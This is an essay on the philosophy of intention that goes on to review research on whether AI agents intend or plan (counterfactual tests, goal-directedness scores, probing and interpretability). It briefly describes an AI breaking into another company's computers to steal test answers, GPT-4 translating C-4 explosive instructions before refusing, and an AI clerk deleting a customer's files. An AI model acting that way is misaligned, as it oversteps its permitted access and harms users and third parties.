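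In "Self to Self" (1996), David Velleman, who also defended cognitivism about intention, examined such expectations more closely. Someone can imagine the battle of Austerlitz from Napoleon's point of view without thinking that he was ever Napoleon. But when Jones pictures the platform as he will see it, he forms an expectation that he will still have, or at least remember, when he gets there, and the view will either match it or surprise him. On Velleman's account, a future self is someone whose point of view the present expectation can reach in this way. He thought this kind of access to a future point of view was what people care about in surviving.

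This explains why expecting to see the platform is more intimate than predicting that somebody will see it. But if the torturer erases A's memories, the person who suffers will not remember A's expectation. On Velleman's account, A could then imagine the pain but not anticipate it from within. Most people would be afraid anyway, and their fear is not obviously confused.

Korsgaard answered Parfit in a 1989 paper, "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency". She argued that people have to regard themselves as unified because they have to act. If one half of Jones's brain favoured going to the station and the other favoured going to the office, he would have to resolve the conflict, because he has only one body to act with. His plans also take time, so when he adopts one he must identify with the man who will carry it out.

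This is a good account of why Jones takes an interest in his own future as an agent, but A can't use it to work out which of the two people who leave the machine he will be. Either of them could take up A's projects, and so could a friend. If Jones finished his aunt's book after her death, he would carry out her plan without becoming her. The view that agents are identified by their deeds therefore fails as an account of persistence, although carrying out one's intentions may be part of what unifies a life.

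### Unwritten tragedies

The claim is more plausible for character. Sartre (1946) held that a person is "nothing else but the sum of his actions". In his view, what people could have done does not count, though they console themselves with the thought that they could have written good books if they had had the leisure, or loved deeply if they had met the right person. He thought Racine's genius was the series of his tragedies, and saw no reason to credit Racine with the ability to write another.

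Sartre applied the same idea to feelings. During the war, a student asked him whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. The student had planned to decide by how much he loved her. Sartre thought the student could not measure his love in advance, because only staying with her would show that it was strong enough to keep him there.

Sartre looked for the pattern in someone's undertakings as a whole, so one failure does not define a person for life. A coward has made himself a coward by giving way, but he can stop being one. Sartre took Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as his starting point, so his claim is about what a conscious person makes of himself, not about how deeds give rise to consciousness.

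David Weissman (2020), in *Agency: Moral Identity and Free Will*, defends the agent's inner side, which Sartre neglects. He argues that a skill is a real feature of the person who has it. A knife cuts because its blade is sharp, and years of practice change a student in some way that makes her able to play. He also complains that schools notice what children achieve but not what they could have achieved, which he thinks wastes talent and leaves people frustrated.

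Racine's career supports Weissman. After *Phèdre* in 1677, he wrote nothing for the stage until *Esther* in 1689, followed by *Athalie* in 1691. Someone who said in 1685 that Racine could write another tragedy would have been right. The later plays proved that he could, but it would be odd to say that they gave him the ability in 1685.

Weissman is less convincing when he accuses Ryle, Wittgenstein and Anscombe of reducing purpose to behaviour. If a companion orders lunch, he says, we could wait to see whether she is a vegetarian, but it is easier to ask. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks only behaviour can reveal an aim. Anscombe did not think so, since she held that people can say what they are doing without observing themselves. Weissman quotes her as saying that there is no such thing as intention for the future, but in that passage she was exploring a supposition she went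 on to reject.

Sartre is still right about achievements. Someone who has never written a novel is not a novelist, however gifted she is. Traits such as kindness and courage lie between abilities and achievements. They are tendencies to choose in certain ways, and a person can have a tendency before she has had occasion to act on it. But people can easily imagine that they are brave, so a record of brave acts is much better evidence of courage than feeling brave.

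Deeds also help produce the tendencies they reveal. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things. Weissman similarly says that a person's moral outlook develops over a lifetime of making decisions, acting on them and judging the effects, and he describes moral identity as an achievement.

### Luck

If people are the sum of what they do, much of what they are depends on luck. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976, in two papers both called "Moral Luck".

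Nagel imagined a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver may be just as careless but meet no child. We blame the first driver more, although nothing under his control was different. Williams considered a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. This driver will feel a special kind of regret because he was the one who did it, and we would think less of him if he felt no more regret than a bystander.

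The driver's regret makes sense because the death has become part of his history, but that does not mean the death has changed what kind of man he is. The two drivers did very different things, but they were equally careless. If character depended on everything a person brings about, the child's running into the road would have made one of them a worse man.

Counting only what people choose to do, and not the results, would not remove the influence of luck, because luck also affects which choices they face. In another of Nagel's examples, a man leaves Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lives there harmlessly. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Suppose that his neighbour, who emigrated in the same year and has led an equally blameless life, would have refused to become one. The two men have the same record, and neither deserves punishment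 for something he never did. But if they really differ, it is in what each would have been willing to do, which a list of their deeds would not show.

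## Can an artificial agent intend or plan?

Nagel's two emigrants had the same record and differed only in how each would have behaved if he had stayed in Germany. We can't rerun a person's life from 1930 to test this, but researchers can restart a computer program from the same point, change one circumstance and see what it does. They can also examine and alter the program's internal workings. Both methods help to determine whether a program can intend an outcome or plan for it.

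There is no agreed definition of an artificial agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI's definition emphasises doing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises control over how to do them. The examples below range from programs that play games to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some language models can also act by using software tools.

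### The intentional stance

In "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers meant it to, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring without having to open the clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

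Any competent player who assumes that a chess program knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Few people could predict that move from the program's circuits, or even from its code.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and over a wide enough range, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. This criterion excludes a lectern, for example, because we can predict nothing new about its behaviour by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there.

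Dennett argued that the stance is more than a convenient way of talking, unlike a driver's remark that the car doesn't want to start. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Any human listener can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only after an immense calculation, and the human's success would look like magic to them. Dennett concluded that they would be missing a real pattern in what people do.

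Like Lewis, Dennett did not need to define "expect" before "want", since we attribute beliefs and desires together. But he required much less of the creature's internal workings than Lewis did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt by MacDermott and colleagues (2024) to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. They rate a system as more goal-directed the better we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is trying to maximise something.

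### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block objected in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that the right behaviour could come from a machine with no intelligence at all. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a certain time, such as an hour. The machine then works like this:

1. The questioner types a remark.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, and picks one.
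3. It prints the next line of that conversation.
4. When the questioner answers, it looks for the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and carries on in the same way.

The machine could seem to make plans, change its mind and apologise for being late. Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

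Nobody could build Block's machine. If the questioner had only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each of eighty turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁸⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Defenders of Dennett can therefore say that anything that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up stored replies. Block could agree that sensible talk is good evidence of intelligence. His argument requires only that such a machine is conceivable, because if it is, intelligence can't consist in behaviour alone.

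Block's machine also stores a reply to every question the questioner might have asked instead, so it would have answered those questions as an intelligent speaker would. If the machine has no intentions, then even knowing how an agent would act in other circumstances is not always enough to show that the agent has intentions.

Language models are far too small to store every conversation, and they can answer questions nobody has asked before, so they are not the kind of machine Block described. His objection does not show that they lack intentions, but it gives us a reason to look at how they produce their answers.

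### If the outcome were coming anyway

Computer scientists have tried to define exactly what it would mean for a program to intend an outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. To apply this test, we need to know what the agent can do, what it thinks each action would cause, and how much it values the results.

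Suppose that a robot can press a button that lights a lamp and makes a noise. The light is worth 10 to it and the noise is worth −2. We compare pressing with not pressing, while holding one or both effects fixed as they would be if the robot pressed:

| What is guaranteed | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| The light | 8 | 10 |
| The noise | 8 | −2 |
| The light and the noise | 8 | 8 |

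The robot intended to turn on the light, because it would do better not to press the button if the light were coming on anyway. The noise was only a side effect, since the robot would still press the button if the noise were going to occur regardless.

The last row doesn't show that the robot intended both effects, even though guaranteeing both makes not pressing as good as pressing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count as intended only the smallest set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, makes some other action at least as good. Guaranteeing the light is enough by itself, so the noise is excluded.

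We sometimes need a set with more than one member, because an agent can have several aims. Suppose Jones values meeting his aunt at 5, missing work at 4, and the walk to the station at −3, so going is worth 6 to him. Staying at home would be worth 5 if his aunt were coming to his house, and 4 if the office were closed. Neither change alone would keep him at home, but both together would, because staying would then be worth 9. By this test, he intends both to meet his aunt and to miss work.

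If missing work were worth only 1 to him, going would be worth 3, and a guaranteed visit from his aunt would be enough to keep him at home. Missing work would then be a welcome side effect. So the test can separate an aim from a minor bonus. But it can't represent Davidson's original example, a person who has two weighty reasons for doing something and acts on only one of them. In the model, agents act on everything they value, in proportion to how much they value it.

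What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If we compare this with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with another job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. This seems reasonable, since we often ask why someone did one thing rather than another.

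More troublingly, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on how finely we divide up the events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man whose body will stop it. The person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model treats the collision and his death as separate events, and intends his death if the model treats them as one. Foot raised this problem, known as the problem of closeness, with her example of the explorers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest treating two events as one when the agent cannot imagine one without the other.

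In another example, studying has a value of −1 to a student, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, which will lead to a job also worth 10. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because the job would follow, but not if only the job were guaranteed, because she would still want the grades. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would stop her studying therefore contains only the grades, so the definition oddly implies that she does not intend to get the job. The suggested repair is to add her sense of accomplishment to the model as another event, which separates the grades as a means from what she values in them. This gives the right result, but we know to add the event only because we already knew what the result should be.

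The test also doesn't solve the problem of the climber whose nerves make him let go of the rope. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he no longer had an alternative when he let go, so he did not let go intentionally. But asking whether he had an alternative is much the same as asking whether he was in control, and control is what defenders of the causal account were trying to explain.

### Guaranteeing the outcome and watching

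In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) extended the test and found two faults in how it treats agents who face uncertainty. Their example is a program that recommends videos and scores points when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with a video running, which scores the most points. Under the 2018 definition, an agent intends to bring about the best result it considers possible. The program would therefore intend the watching that happens while the user is asleep, which it can't influence, but not the watching it chose the video to produce.

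Ward and colleagues correct this by guaranteeing an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's own choice would produce it. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own picture of the world. The definition covers only the aim with which an agent acts, not its intentions for the future.

We rarely know what a program values or how it represents the world, so Ward and colleagues add a version that relies only on behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the program then acts differently. The two versions give the same answer if the program always does what is best by its own standards, however the experimenter changes the situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The procedure resembles the devaluation test for rats, but the experimenter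 changes whether the outcome depends on the action rather than what the outcome is worth.

The clearest example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran right as usual. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once a coin was within reach. So the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not, although both would have run to the same place on the original levels.

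The same uncertainty could arise outside games. Suppose a program taking a test broke into another company's computers. We could not tell from the break-in alone whether it was trying to steal the answers or to find out how the test was scored. We would have to ask whether it would still have broken in if it had already had the answers.

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help.

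In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

A third case is harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 had not connected the instructions with explosives until the user named C-4, just as Oedipus did not know that the man he killed on the road was his father. Or perhaps it had recognised them from the start, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

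On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a general difficulty with testing language models, because an experimenter can usually guarantee something only by stating it, and any new sentence may affect the reply in other ways. The evidence also comes from a few illustrative conversations, not a systematic study.

A test for intention can also be too inclusive. A thermostat stops heating if something else is keeping the room warm. Under Ward's definition, this is not a change of course, because the thermostat is still following the rule "heat when cold". But when Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, they counted any reply with a different meaning as a change of course, and the thermostat would also pass by that looser standard.

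*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of "agency" and an "intention quotient" for programs that make decisions under uncertainty. After an accident, an investigator would use them to help decide who was responsible, partly by comparing the accident with variations on it.

### How hard does a program try?

The tests so far ask which outcomes a program is aiming at. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a program uses its abilities when someone gives it a goal. An unskilled player can try hard and lose, so they compare a model's score with what it could have achieved:

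goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A value of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were typically off by several per cent, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm. The model then improves on random choice by 1.5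 cm, compared with 2 cm for the simulated builder, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the program running the task replaced one in five of the model's actions with a random one and sometimes interrupted the model with a Wikipedia extract.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. The models could estimate a block's height fairly well when that was their only task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been chance.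 Prompting the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the scores are mainly of interest for what they measure. We can't tell from a low score whether a model lacked motivation or misjudged what the task required. Everitt and colleagues describe a low score as unwillingness to use an ability, but someone who badly wants to build the tallest tower may still fail to realise that careful measurement matters. Because the goal comes from the instructions, a high score doesn't show that the model has any aims of its own.

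Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. They use "intentionality" to mean behaving as if one had intentions, not in the philosophical sense of being about something. Evaluators would give a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five qualities: having a stable purpose, foreseeing consequences, starting actions unprompted, persisting over time, and choosing means that fit its ends. The average places the system on one of five levels, numbered 0 to 4. For instance, a system with an average of at least 3.0 but below 3.6 is on level 3.

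Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tried this scale on real systems. They illustrate it with an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer and scores about 3.0, and they suggest that the lawyer should approve its important clauses. The levels are meant to guide human supervision, for which a rough scale may be good enough. But the average can overstate intention. A system that scored 4 on everything except foresight, and 0 on foresight, would average 3.2 and reach level 3, although it anticipated nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari would also look at the separate scores, which seem more informative.

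### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid with walls, one step at a time, and could see the whole grid throughout. It chose the best step less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no reliable difference.

On some grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Of the steps that took the model off the best route, 75 per cent led towards the key.

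Since the model usually ignored the useless key, it had presumably fetched the key on the other grids in order to open the door. The 17 per cent of cases in which it did not ignore the useless key are harder to explain. The model may have acted from something like habit, or it may have wrongly taken the key to be part of the task, because the instructions explained what keys and doors were for. As with the devaluation test in people, watching the behaviour more closely may not settle which explanation is right.

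Arghal and colleagues therefore used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming steps. The activity contained more information about the layout and the later steps before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next step afterwards.

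The model's moves were broadly consistent with its internal map. Such maps are relevant to Chisholm's attempts to define expectation, which failed when Jones was wrong about where he was. If researchers can identify the location a program represents as its own, they can judge whether a wrong turn would have made sense if its map had been correct. But a probe can find information that a network contains and never uses. To show that a program acts on a plan, researchers need to change the plan and see whether the program's behavior changes.

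### Changing the plan

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Looking ahead helps because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network had learned by trial and error, from rewards for solving puzzles, and nobody had programmed it to plan.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity, for each square, whether the player would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. The probes recovered whole routes that the network had not yet begun to follow. The researchers then altered the network's activity to represent a different route, and the network usually took that route, even when a shorter one was available. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move,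 and the routes the probes recovered improved during that time.

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network the same year. Some parts of the network extend a path forwards from a box, while others extend one backwards from a marked square. The strength of the activity helps determine which competing path survives.

This comes close to what Castelfranchi described as a true goal. The network represents where the box should end up, finds a route there, and follows it. When the researchers changed the represented route, the behaviour changed to match, so the representation helped cause the behaviour. But the network is limited to one kind of puzzle.

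Language models seem less likely to plan, because they produce text one word or part of a word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for planning in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. It completed the couplet by comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit's.

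At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found activity that represented "rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it". "Habit", another possible rhyme, was represented there too. This is evidence against the possibility that the model improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity that represented "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. In tests on 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

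The words in the middle of the line also changed, since a line that leads up to "green" has to be about something other than a rabbit. The state at the line break therefore influenced both the final word and the words leading to it. In this respect it resembles the ideomotor principle, in which the idea of an effect selects the movement. However, the plan is very short, and the researchers had to trace the model's workings in a simplified copy, so they may have missed other parts of the process.

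### Predicting a word and choosing it

Someone might reply that the model is only predicting. Developers first train a language model to continue text that other people wrote, and guessing the rhyme first helps predict the second line of a couplet. On this view, the activity for "rabbit" is an expectation about how the poem will end, and no more an intention than the porter's expectation that Jones's aunt will arrive.

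The experiment with "green" suggests otherwise. The porter should correct his expectation if the aunt does not arrive. But when the researchers inserted "green", the model changed the line to fit the word instead of correcting the word to fit the rhyme. In this respect, the model is more like the shopper, whose purchases should match his list, than the detective who records what he buys.

But this contrast depends partly on what happens to the output. Suppose the model is reading someone else's poem and only estimating the next word. The same activity for "rabbit" might occur at the line break, and if the poet writes "habit" instead, the model has made a bad prediction. If the model is writing the poem itself, each word it produces becomes part of the text, so the same activity helps to bring about the ending it represents. The state would then be much like one of Velleman's self-fulfilling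 expectations, though without the desire that Velleman thought made such an expectation an intention.

Most language models that people use have had further training, in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others. After that, a model's output is no longer simply an estimate of what a human writer would write next. This weakens the objection but does not prove that the model intends anything, since rewards can also produce habits.

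### Playing a part

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a language model as playing a character. When the model writes that it wants to help, it is producing what a helpful character would say, just as an actor playing Macbeth can say he will kill Duncan without intending to.

This is a good reason not to take a model's descriptions of its own aims at face value. It also fits the banana game, since the model took up that aim only because of an instruction, and a different instruction would have given it a different aim.

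The comparison with an actor is less helpful when the model can take real actions. The actor takes care that nobody gets hurt and would stop at once if the dagger turned out to be real, so he doesn't intend to kill Duncan. But when a program plays a clerk who deletes a customer's files, the files really are deleted. We can ask whether it would have stopped on finding that they were real, or would have done something else if they were going to be deleted anyway. If it keeps trying to delete them despite every obstacle, calling this a performance does little to distinguish it from really intending to delete them. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a system playing a dangerous character could do real harm if it can send emails or use other tools.

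We might still ask whether the aim belongs to the character or to the network that produces it, since the same network can play the clerk in one conversation and a customer with opposite aims in another. But this question is about which agent has the intention, so it arises only if some agent has one.

### Keeping to a plan

For Bratman, forming an intention settles a question, so the agent can stop deliberating and build further plans on the answer. Ferreira (2026) takes up this idea in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* and argues that a language model can reason fluently without holding on to any commitment. He also points out that most current systems act only when a request or other event prompts them, whereas a person's intention can stay inactive until the right moment.

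Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. One player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model can say that it has thought of an object and give consistent answers. But if we regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. So it need not have settled on any object when it said that it had.

The couplet is partly similar. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates, which is hard to reconcile with being settled on one. As the line continues, the words already written leave fewer good endings. Someone could call the intention more definite by then, much as Brandom thinks an intention gains content in the course of the deed.

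Developers can supply some of the missing stability from outside by giving a model a memory, or by having it write down a plan and reread it before each step. Chiappetta and Mahari treat this kind of persistence as something designers can increase or reduce. People also store intentions outside their heads, in shopping lists and diaries. A list keeps an intention going only if it affects what its owner does next, and the same is true of a program's plan file. A program passes the tests that Bratman used to tell the terror bomber from the strategic bomber if it reads its plan, rejects actions that conflict with it and looks for another way when a step fails.

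If an agent lacks lasting commitments, that is mainly a reason to doubt that it has intentions for the future, and less a reason to doubt that it has an aim in what it is doing now. A program that forgets everything at the end of a conversation can't intend to meet anyone next Tuesday, but while solving a puzzle it may still push a box to the left in order to get it round a corner.
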